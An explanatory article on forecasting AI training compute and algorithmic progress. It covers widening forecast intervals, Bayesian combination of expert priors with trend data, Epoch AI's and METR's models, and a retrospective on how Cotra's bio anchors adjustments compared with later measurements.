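Shlyakhter found that a widened normal curve fitted the physics data so poorly that he could rule it out. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Because Farmer and Lafond estimated the size of the shocks from only five changes, they compared their errors with a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, which already has much fatter tails than a normal curve. A forecaster with a short record can use the same distribution.

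Widening only one side of the distribution makes sense when the known risks all point in one direction. For training compute, the limit on run length and the slower growth of chip sales could both push growth below the trend. A forecaster can allow for this by joining two half-normal curves at the fitted rate, each holding half of the probability, with a standard deviation of 0.20 orders of magnitude a year below and 0.10 above. The 90% range becomes 2.0x to 6.1x a year. The median stays at 0.62, but the mean falls to 0.58, so she has already lowered the expected growth rate. If she then lowers the centre because of chip sales, she counts that obstacle twice.

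Farmer and Lafond's record only weakly supports giving the distribution a longer tail toward slow progress. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Longer forecasts

A constant factor already makes the range for total growth wider every year, since an error in the rate accumulates. It is enough if the future rate is constant and merely unknown. If the rate itself wanders, the factor has to increase with the horizon. Suppose the growth rate changes by a random amount each year, with standard deviation s. The average rate over τ years then has a standard deviation of about

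$$\sigma(\tau) = \sqrt{0.041^2 + \frac{s^2\tau}{3}}$$

Choosing s = 0.11 reproduces the running example's 0.15 at five years.

| Horizon | σ, OOM a year | Widening factor | 90% range of total growth, OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0.5–0.7 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.9–1.6 |
| 5 years | 0.15 | 3.7 | 1.9–4.4 |
| 10 years | 0.21 | 5.1 | 2.8–9.7 |

The evidence that the factor should increase with the forecast horizon is mixed. Coverage worsened with distance in the freerangestats.info simulation. In the US energy projections, errors relative to the published ranges were about the same for forecasts made three, five and seven years ahead, because the forecasters had given the longer forecasts wider ranges. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they fitted longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, as would happen if the rate were stable. But they had selected technologies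 that improved throughout, and growth in training compute rose from about 0.18 OOM a year before 2010 to 0.60 afterwards. With s = 0.11, a change of that size would be typical over about 14 years. An increasing factor therefore looks more realistic for compute, even though the historical change was closer to a jump than a drift.

### Checking the width against past forecasts

An obvious objection to this widening is that a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any of the factors in the first table, which run from 1.7 to 3.8, and that no outcome can prove a wide enough range wrong. The ten-year range above also spans nearly seven orders of magnitude, which is little help to anyone planning a power station.

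However, a scoring rule can penalise width. A common rule for 90% intervals adds the width of the interval to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Over five years the unwidened interval is 0.67 OOM wide and the widened one 2.47. If growth stays on the trend, the narrow interval scores much better. It scores worse once the outcome is more than 0.09 OOM (a factor of 1.23) beyond its edge. If the expert is right and compute grows by 2.0 OOM, the narrow interval scores about 16 and the wide one 2.5. Averaged over many forecasts, such scores penalise a widening factor of 10 as well as a factor of 1, which is no widening.

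The forecaster tests candidate factors on many hindcasts and keeps the one that scores best. This works poorly on AI compute alone, because the period since 2018 fits only one full five-year forecast with a few years left over for the fit. Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection, whose range proved too narrow, adds only one more case. Using forecast errors from other technologies provides thousands of forecasts, but far fewer independent ones. Because their forecasts overlap heavily in time, Farmer and Lafond tested their results against simulated copies of the whole dataset instead of counting each forecast as separate evidence.

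The forecaster still has to choose which past errors resemble hers, and that choice alone changes Shlyakhter's factor from 1.8 to 3.8. He accepted the criticism that a default factor ignores the specifics of a study. He responded by calculating the ordinary uncertainty first, then applying the factor as a separate, stated step that a reader can undo. Separating the step is especially useful when someone later combines the trend with a prior by Bayes' rule, because a factor of 3.7 divides the weight of the trend data by about 13.

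## How does a prior belief about a growth rate combine with trend data?

Bayes' rule combines a belief and a set of data into a single distribution. For a growth rate r and trend data D,

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$$

Here p(r) is the forecaster's prior belief, and p(D | r), the likelihood, is the probability of those data if r were the true rate. She multiplies the two at every value of r and rescales the products so that they sum to one, which gives the *posterior*, her updated distribution. (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give a full introduction.)

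When prior and likelihood are both normal curves, the multiplication has an exact answer. Let the prior have centre m and standard deviation s, and let the fitted trend have rate r̂ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the curves adds their exponents, and the sum of two quadratics is another quadratic:

$$-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(r-\hat r)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2v^2} + \text{constant}$$

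Matching the terms in r² and in r on the two sides gives

$$\frac{1}{v^2}=\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu = v^2\left(\frac{m}{s^2}+\frac{\hat r}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

So the posterior is normal too, and each source counts in proportion to one over its variance, which statisticians call its *precision*.

### Two widths, two answers

The hypothetical expert's estimate of 0.40 OOM a year has a standard deviation of 0.10, so its precision (one divided by the variance) is 100. The fitted trend has a raw standard error of 0.041, so its precision is 595. The expert's estimate therefore gets 14% of the weight, and the combined rate is 0.59 OOM a year. Widening the trend's standard deviation to 0.15 lowers its precision to 44, which raises the expert's weight to 69% and lowers the combined rate to 0.47.

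| Standard deviation of the trend | Expert's share | Combined rate, OOM a year | Standard deviation | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041 (raw) | 14% | 0.59 | 0.038 | 870x |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.071 | 350x |
| 0.15 (widened) | 69% | 0.47 | 0.083 | 220x |

The rows use the same expert belief and the same data, and differ only in the judged width. That width determines which source gets more weight, and here it changes five-year growth by a factor of four. The two sources get equal weight at a widening factor of 2.4. Precedents for widening range from 1.7 to 3.8, so a forecaster could cite precedent for giving either source more weight.

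The wider figure has a justification in Bayes' rule itself, which requires the prior and the data to concern the same quantity. Here they don't: the fit measures growth between 2018 and 2024, while the expert is talking about the next five years. Suppose the future rate equals the past rate plus an unknown change with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The fit then measures the future rate with variance

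$$\sigma^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \tau^2, \qquad 0.15^2 \approx 0.041^2 + 0.144^2$$

A forecaster who uses the raw 0.041 is assuming that τ is zero, so that the rate cannot change.

A longer record would therefore barely help. Even if the past rate were known exactly, σ would still be 0.144 and the expert's share would be 68%. Growth during the forecast period is much more informative. Suppose compute grew by 0.62 OOM in the first year, with a yearly scatter of 0.10. That observation would have a precision of 100, more than twice that of the whole widened record since 2018, and would raise the combined rate from 0.47 to 0.53.

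The combined standard deviation of 0.083 is smaller than that of either the expert's belief or the trend data alone. This is correct only if the expert's belief is not already based on the same data.

### Where a prior comes from

A prior can come from a *reference class*, a set of comparable cases. A forecaster can collect the growth rates of many other technologies, such as the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's data, and use their average and spread as the prior for a new one. Training compute fits badly into that class, however. Sometimes the class has only one member. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's 2023 timelines model started from the rate in computer vision, 0.4 OOM a year, and multiplied it by a factor for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative models might be. The factor has a median of 0.66 in the published specification.

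A forecaster can also use a causal model to derive the growth of training runs from whatever limits them. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, a running list of its analyses, computing capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year, while compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If the largest run keeps a constant share of the world's capacity, it grows by 0.41 OOM a year, close to the expert's figure. If it instead grows with its developer's compute spending, and compute per dollar rises 1.49x a year, it grows by 0.65 to 0.78 OOM a year. The higher range can't last, since the supply of chips grows more slowly. The forecaster still has to judge how long it will last, but the model makes that judgment explicit enough for others to debate.

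Finally, a forecaster can ask people for quantiles and fit a curve through them. Suppose the expert had said she was 80% sure growth would be between 1.9x and 3.4x a year. In base-10 logs, those limits are 0.28 and 0.53, with a midpoint of 0.40. Half the distance between them is 0.126, and 80% of a normal curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation is 0.126 / 1.28, or 0.10. The forecaster can check the fit by asking for a third quantile. If she gave a median of 3x, which is 0.48 in logs and well above the midpoint, a symmetric curve would misrepresent her belief.

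Epoch AI filled several gaps in its 2023 model this way. One input was how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical predictor to tell an AI's writing from a person's. Epoch AI drew on an internal poll to set a median of 53, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. On a log scale, the 85th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.04 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is 0.71 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI called this input perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, and fitting a distribution to the estimates doesn't make it less subjective.

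### Estimating the prior from many series

With enough similar series, the spread of the prior no longer has to be a guess. A *hierarchical model* assumes that each series has its own rate, drawn from a common distribution with mean M and standard deviation ω, and estimates M and ω together with all the separate rates. If a series' own data give its rate with error s, the share of its estimate that comes from those data is

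$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s^2}$$

and M supplies the rest. With ω = 0.10, a technology with a long record and an error of 0.03 keeps 92% of its own estimate. One with a short record and an error of 0.20 keeps 20%.

The United Nations' population projections, which have used hierarchical models for fertility and life expectancy since the mid-2010s, are a well-established example. In the fertility model, each country has its own pace of decline, drawn from a distribution that the UN estimates from all countries at once. The estimate for a country with poor records therefore ends up close to the worldwide pattern, while the estimate for a country with a long, clear record depends mostly on that country's own data. The UN then simulates many possible futures for each country and reports the range.

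AI forecasters have only a few comparable series rather than two hundred countries, so ω is itself poorly known and they need a prior for it as well. The method has been more useful in AI evaluations, where there are more models and tasks to compare. *HiBayES* (2025), for example, is a framework for hierarchical analysis of evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) contains a good and a bad example of a prior on the same parameter. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting error, a penalty on the squares of these curves' slopes that had the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. Such a prior makes the curves too shallow, which understates how much success depends on task length. When METR instead pulled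 the slopes towards their average, a stronger pull gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fit. The predictions were best when all models had the same slope.

### When the prior and the data disagree

In the normal formula, the combined standard deviation v does not depend on how far apart the two sources are. Suppose the trend gives growth of 0.62 OOM a year, the expert now expects growth to stop altogether, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10. The formula then gives a combined estimate of 0.31 OOM a year with a 90% range of 0.19 to 0.43, which excludes both original estimates.

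A large gap between the prior belief and the trend data is usually a sign that one of them is wrong, and heavy-tailed distributions can represent that possibility. Under a normal curve, each further step away from the centre cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, so the combined rate can't move far from either source. Far out on a Student curve, each further step cuts it by a smaller factor. If only one source has heavy tails, the combined rate moves towards the other source as the gap widens.

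The table gives the most probable combined rate when the trend is 0.62 and both sources have a scale of 0.10. The heavy-tailed versions use a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Expert's rate | Both normal | Expert heavy-tailed | Trend heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

When the expert's estimate is 0.40, the tail shape makes no difference. As the estimate gets more extreme, a heavy-tailed prior moves the combined estimate back towards the trend. The forecaster should therefore give heavier tails to the source she would abandon first, and decide which one that is before she sees the gap between the expert's estimate and the trend. If she gives both sources heavy tails, the posterior splits into two peaks once the gap exceeds about 0.35, which fairly represents her uncertainty about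 which source to believe.

### Updating on transformative AI that has not arrived

Bayes' rule can also update a prior on the fact that something has not happened. Epoch AI's 2023 model started with a distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), based mainly on scaling laws for language models. The distribution gave some probability to requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. Since no training run had yet produced TAI, Epoch AI shifted probability towards higher requirements.

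It could have deleted everything below 10²⁵. Instead it treated TAI as a random arrival whose yearly rate rises with compute to the power 0.3. It chose the scale so that a requirement of R means one expected arrival a year when training runs reach R. It then counted 8 years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 2 years at 10²³ and 1 year at 10²⁵. If Cᵢ is the compute in each period and tᵢ its length, the chance of seeing no TAI is

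$$P(\text{none} \mid R) = \exp\left(-\sum_i t_i \left(\frac{C_i}{R}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

Take a simplified prior with four equally likely requirements.

| Requirement, FLOP | Prior | Chance of no TAI so far | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 25% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 25% | 22% | 12% |
| 10²⁷ | 25% | 68% | 37% |
| 10³⁰ | 25% | 95% | 51% |

The evidence nearly eliminates the lowest requirement and halves the probability of the second. The exponent does slightly more than set how smooth the update is, although Epoch AI says that is all it does. With an exponent of 1, the evidence would barely lower the probability of a requirement of 10²⁷, and the posterior for 10³⁰ would be 43% instead of 51%.

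The method is sound if the original distribution did not already account for the absence of TAI. This condition plausibly holds for the scaling laws. It's less clear for the inputs from the internal poll, because the staff who answered knew that GPT-4 had not transformed the economy.

Epoch AI also made an adjustment in the other direction, because its method gives something closer to an upper bound than a central estimate. It multiplied each value's distance from 10²⁵ on the log scale by 5/7, which turns a requirement of 10³² into 10³⁰. Epoch AI chose that factor by judgment and did not derive it from a likelihood.

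### Exponential growth, or something faster?

Some forecasters expect AI time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested whether the data can distinguish this from exponential growth. He fitted a single Bayesian model to METR's task results, in which each task has a difficulty and each AI model has an ability that depends on its release date. He tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons; a quadratic and a power law, both of which can accelerate; and an S-curve that levels off.

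All four curves fitted about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic reached it ten months earlier, in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years the gap grew to 31 months. The straight line reached it in July 2032 and the quadratic in December 2029, while the S-curve almost never did. "Your priors rule here," Moss concludes. A forecaster who gives the straight line 80% weight and the quadratic 20% gets an average date of January 2032 for the 125-year horizon, and one who reverses the weights gets June 2030.

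Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, which suggests that the data carry little or no information about it. The data were more informative about the power law, which allowed growth to be faster or slower than exponential. Its posterior did not support slower-than-exponential growth.

Moss's main analysis leaves out most of the early models. A commenter from METR guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the full record since 2019. When Moss added the older models, the candidate curves still fitted about equally well, but the record had a kink that no smooth curve followed easily. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* likewise finds that faster-than-exponential growth is not yet well supported on METR's own measure. The shape of the trend matters for published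 forecasts because the AI Futures Project's timelines model is highly sensitive to exactly how fast growth accelerates, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

Assumptions other than priors also matter in such models. Moss's 80% horizons were roughly ten times shorter than METR's. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that they had treated tasks without a measured human time differently. Moss thinks the issue moves forecast dates by at most about a year.

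### When the prior drives the answer

In the running example, one person's opinion gets 69% of the weight. A sceptic could fairly say that the trend has too little influence on the result and that the forecaster should report the data alone.

But a calculation without an informative prior still assumes something about the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster claims to know only that the doubling time is between 3 and 24 months. If she spreads her belief evenly over doubling times, her median is 13.5 months, or growth of 1.9x a year, but if she spreads it evenly over the number of doublings per year, her median is 4.8x. In *The rise and fall of Bayesian statistics* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman complains of a "Bayesian cringe", the feeling that one must apologise for using prior information. He admits that his own textbooks often use flat priors, with results he wouldn't really believe.

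The better reply to the sceptic is to publish the result under several priors. In this example, the second prior belongs to an invented forecaster who reasons from company budgets, and the third is deliberately vague.

| Prior, OOM a year | Trend at 0.041 | Trend at 0.10 | Trend at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Budgets: 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Vague: 0.40 ± 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

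The choice of prior changes five-year growth by a factor of at most 1.6 with the trend's raw standard error, but by a factor of 11 with the widened one. As the last column shows, the forecast then depends heavily on whose prior the reader accepts.

Each prior also implies predictions about data, which the forecaster can check. The vague prior is less modest than it looks, because it gives a 9% chance that training compute shrinks and a 9% chance that it grows more than 10,000-fold in five years. Under the expert's prior, with the raw standard error, a fitted rate at least as far from 0.40 as 0.62 had a 4% chance. If the expert thinks the past and future rates are the same, she needs to explain that discrepancy. With the trend's standard error widened to 0.15, the chance is 22% and the conflict mostly disappears, because the expert is then predicting a change in the rate.

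The same problem has recently come up in work on capability indices, with much larger models. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per AI model, to a Bayesian method, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or compute. Forecasters can therefore fit a trend to the index without getting back a growth rate that its makers had put in. Small technical choices still affect the index, however. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) found that it is sensitive to how scores of 100% are clipped (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

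*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, had to rely more on priors. It splits capability into four skills, but only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions repeated runs of the model settled on different sets of skills. The lab added a firm prior that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and a soft one that each new release in a model family improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. With these priors, all the runs agreed on the skills, and the model predicted left-out scores better. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by months or years, and the lab published both sets of dates. The soft prior is awkward for forecasting because it assumes the improvement over time that a trend line is supposed to measure. Nobody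 had tested any frontier model on one of the four skills, answering older question sets, so the newest models' positions on it came from the prior. The lab left that skill out of its forecasts.

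## How have compute-based timeline models adjusted hardware and algorithmic trends?

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model used one rate for the fall in computing prices and another for algorithmic progress. She had a historical trend for each but adjusted both by hand, without a formula or a distribution around the result. Her choices can now be checked against later measurements.

### From 16 months to two years or more

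Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one only until it matched AlexNet's performance, and counted the operations. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. A curve fitted to the six points showed the required compute halving about every 16 months, or 0.23 orders of magnitude of progress a year. She also noted that commercial software for a class of optimization problems had halved its running time on fixed hardware every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

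Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She chose not to study it in detail because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Instead, she used a summary by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who read Grace's six domains as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra started from the published halving times and lengthened them, because she thought it plausible that both sources overstated the progress to expect on a transformative task. Researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but she reasoned that nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. Any gains would have to come through proxies such as image classifiers and language models. Halving the compute might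 also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes her reasoning at length.

Her final estimates had algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2 to 3.5 years, which is growth of 1.4x down to 1.2x a year. The estimate varied with the biological anchor, as Hadshar (2023) explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. If an anchor already puts the compute requirement very low, algorithms have less room to reduce it further.

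Cotra gave no number for the shading itself, so Hadshar reconstructed one. She guessed that the fast end of Cotra's range had been 14 months before the adjustment. It was 24 months afterwards, which implies a factor of 1.7:

$$\frac{24}{14} \approx 1.7, \qquad \frac{36}{1.7} \approx 21$$

Hadshar took the slow end as 36 months, and dividing that by the same factor of 1.7 gives 21 months. This fits a forecaster who trusted Hernandez and Brown more than Grace. Using the full 3.5 years (42 months) instead gives 25 months. Cotra's final values are 1.5 to 2.6 times slower than the 16-month trend, so 1.7 is a rough figure for her adjustment.

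She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model. She saw "massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward" and expected some readers to prefer shading downward.

### A slow recent trend against a fast older one

For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years, until it reached a limit. Prices had fallen faster than this until the mid-2000s, while chip performance was doubling every one to two years (Moore's law), but from 2008 to 2018 they halved only every three to four years.

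*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of the model, quotes her reasons. She thought the slower recent trend was probably more informative, all else being equal, and likely reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware technology, so she didn't think it made sense to project a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was much better than the V100 it replaced, which suggested a doubling time closer to 2 to 2.5 years.

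She described this as weighing considerations but gave no weights. The midpoints of the two ranges are 1.5 and 3.5 years, and their average happens to equal her figure of 2.5. Averaging the growth rates with equal weights would have given 2.1 years. Getting 2.5 years from the growth rates requires putting about 30% of the weight on the older trend.

Cotra also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-off improvement of about sixfold within five to ten years. More efficient communication between chips and memory would contribute a factor of 3, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for arithmetic would contribute a factor of 2. This gain does much to support her 2.5-year halving time for prices. If prices kept halving every 3.5 years and the sixfold gain came on top, the total improvement after 20 years would be 2.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 at her rate. After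 50 years it would be 5.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 6.0, so the later decades of her forecast need a further source of improvement, such as optical computing, which she mentioned as a possibility.

She considered the hardware forecast most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. Of all the report's quantitative estimates, she called the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because industry specialists write detailed price forecasts that she hadn't read.

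In 2022 she corrected the starting level and left the rate alone. The A100 delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the V100 she had used as a reference. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed. And developers were now using about half of their chips' theoretical speed, up from a third. With the middle of each range, the correction is

$$2.5 \times 2.5 \times 1.5 \approx 9.4$$

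Her original 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 becomes 9.4 × 10¹⁷. Two halvings of the price then give 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, which Hadshar lists as the revised forecast. At 2.5 years per halving, a 9.4x error in the starting level equals eight years of progress. A forecaster who debates only how fast prices fall can easily miss an error of that size.

The critic thought the slope should be lower. He found the argument from the longer record weak and the argument from a single new chip even weaker. He put only a 20% chance on a robust, lasting speed-up in price-performance and expected halving times of three to four years or longer. One commenter replied that compute for AI training could fall in price faster than compute in general because of specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic.

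So far the commenter looks right. Epoch AI has measured performance per dollar for AI chips improving 1.49x a year since 2023, which compounds to 7.3-fold over five years. Cotra's rate gives 4-fold, and the critic's 3.5-year doubling time gives 2.7-fold. On these data, Cotra adjusted the recent trend in the right direction but by too little. However, a few years of data from an AI boom can't show whether a fifty-year forecast is right.

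### Epoch AI's multiplier

Epoch AI's 2023 timelines model also took its rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition and reduced it, but it shows the reduction as a separate factor. The baseline rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The factor, which Epoch AI calls the "domain transfer multiplier", comes from a poll of its staff.

The multiplier has a lognormal distribution with parameters −0.410 and 0.488, which puts its median at 0.66 and its 80% interval at 0.36 to 1.24. The staff therefore gave about a 20% chance that progress towards transformative models would be faster than in vision, a possibility for which Cotra's single values left no room. At the medians, algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.27 OOM, or 1.8x, a year. (Both models also cap the total gain.)

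The two models adjust the growth rate by almost the same amount. Lengthening a halving time by a factor of 1.7 multiplies the growth rate by 0.59, and Epoch AI's median multiplier was 0.66. Epoch AI got a faster rate mainly because it started from a newer estimate for vision, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, that was nearly twice the rate Hernandez and Brown had found.

Parts of the page's appendix are out of date, which matters to anyone reproducing the model. The appendix still gives the baseline as a normal distribution with mean 0.550 and standard deviation 0.156, which corresponds to an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75. That interval was the staff's own estimate of the rate, and according to the page's change log, Epoch AI replaced it with the vision data on 31 July 2023. It revised the interval again that October. With the appendix's value, median growth is 2.3x a year instead of 1.8x,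 or 67x instead of 21x after five years. The appendix's figure for growth in spending is also outdated.

### What later measurements found

Epoch AI estimated from hundreds of published results that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes behind an update to the AI 2027 timelines forecast, gives the average from that work as 2.5x to 2.8x a year. Alexander uses 3.0x for Epoch AI's figure and 1.3x for Cotra's model, both from John Crox's report card on a successor model by Tom Davidson.

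Over five years the difference compounds:

$$1.3^5 \approx 3.7, \qquad 3^5 = 243$$

After five years, the later rate gives a training run 65 times as much effective compute as Cotra's rate does. The corresponding gap for hardware prices was less than a factor of two.

| Source of the rate | Growth a year | Halving time | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 1.3x | 32 months | 3.7x |
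| Hernandez and Brown, unshaded | 1.7x | 16 months | 13x |
| Epoch AI's 2023 model, at the medians | 1.8x | 14 months | 21x |
| Epoch AI's language model trend, as Alexander gives it | 3x | 8 months | 243x |

The newer estimates do not converge on 3x. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each AI model, then assumed that the score C depends on training compute F as

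$$C = k \log F + b$$

where k says how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and they had enough data on three families, all from Meta's LaMA line of open models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

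$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent's denominator. The estimate is 5x a year from the LLaMA family alone and 4x from LLaMA 2, but 20x from LLaMA 3.1. Together, their intervals run from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range from 3x to 40x.

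Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they measure different things. The first, from Epoch AI, is for the compute needed to train a model. So is the second, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third is based on the price of using open models after subtracting the fall in hardware prices, so it is for the compute needed to *run* a model. Cotra's model needs a rate for training compute.

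The highest published figure measures how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about 60x from one way of summarising the data and 16x from the median slope. Its author expected about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few models drive the result, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with more compute, so almost any later model looks like a huge advance. Without these models, the commenter expected the method to agree with earlier work. That seems a good reason to keep the 60x figure out of a model of frontier training, although the figure may describe quite well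 how fast a capability spreads to developers with less hardware.

Reviews give widely different ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x.

The most recent pooled estimate is lower than most of these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined one estimate for running models, 1.17 log points or 3.2x a year, with three for training. The result was 0.92 log points, or 2.5x a year, with a range from about 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli wanted the rate for running models, but he added the training estimates because his one estimate of it came from a small set of models over a short period. His average therefore mixes two quantities. It equals 0.40 OOM a year in base-10 logs, the same as the vision baseline that Epoch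 AI thought it should reduce.

Tadepalli used simulations to study whether AI research could accelerate itself with no growth in compute or staff. Knowing the rate of algorithmic progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for the five other inputs together. Cotra gave algorithmic progress the least attention of her main inputs, and six years later published estimates still disagree about it the most.

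### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

Nearly all of these models treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs whose growth rates can be added. Adding them is valid only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a very large one. Ho and colleagues explicitly make this assumption because they lacked the data to test it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that algorithmic efficiency gains in language models depend on scale. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the gains the paper reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute, on a log scale and under its extrapolation assumptions. The measured rate of progress therefore depends strongly on which older algorithm is the reference point.

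Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar view from a review of published models and some small experiments. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago added known improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to advances that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Another of his examples is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Its developers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where it seemed to offer little benefit, and it became important only once models grew.

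Tom Davidson disputes this reading, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can now afford frontier runs. Josephson calls the point fair but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outsiders have. Josephson's own evidence is limited because he did not compare results across several scales, judged models by how well they predict text rather than by what they can do, and left out everything developers do after initial training.

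The dispute has a practical consequence for anyone who shades one of the trends. Suppose algorithms contribute 0.48 OOM a year (3x) while training compute grows by 0.62, and the hypothetical expert is right that compute growth will slow to 0.40. If the two are independent, the total falls from 1.10 to 0.88 OOM a year. Now suppose that 88% of the algorithmic gain rises and falls in proportion to the growth of compute, which is a crude way to represent scale dependence. The algorithmic rate becomes

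$$0.48 \times \left(0.12 + 0.88 \times \frac{0.40}{0.62}\right) \approx 0.33$$

and the total falls to 0.73. After five years, the forecaster who adjusted only the compute trend would overestimate effective compute by a factor of nearly six.

Scale dependence may also explain why Cotra's source gave such a low rate. Hernandez and Brown measured the savings at AlexNet's level of performance, which took less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach. Cotra's model needed the savings at scales millions of times larger.

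### How much of the error was the shading?

Alexander attributes most of the model's failure to its estimate of algorithmic progress. He points out that progress appears about ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, than on hard ones, where many remain. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had expected progress on a narrow benchmark to overstate progress at the frontier, but it understated it. Even within image recognition, the 0.4 OOM a year in Epoch AI's model corresponds to halving the compute needed every nine months rather than every sixteen.

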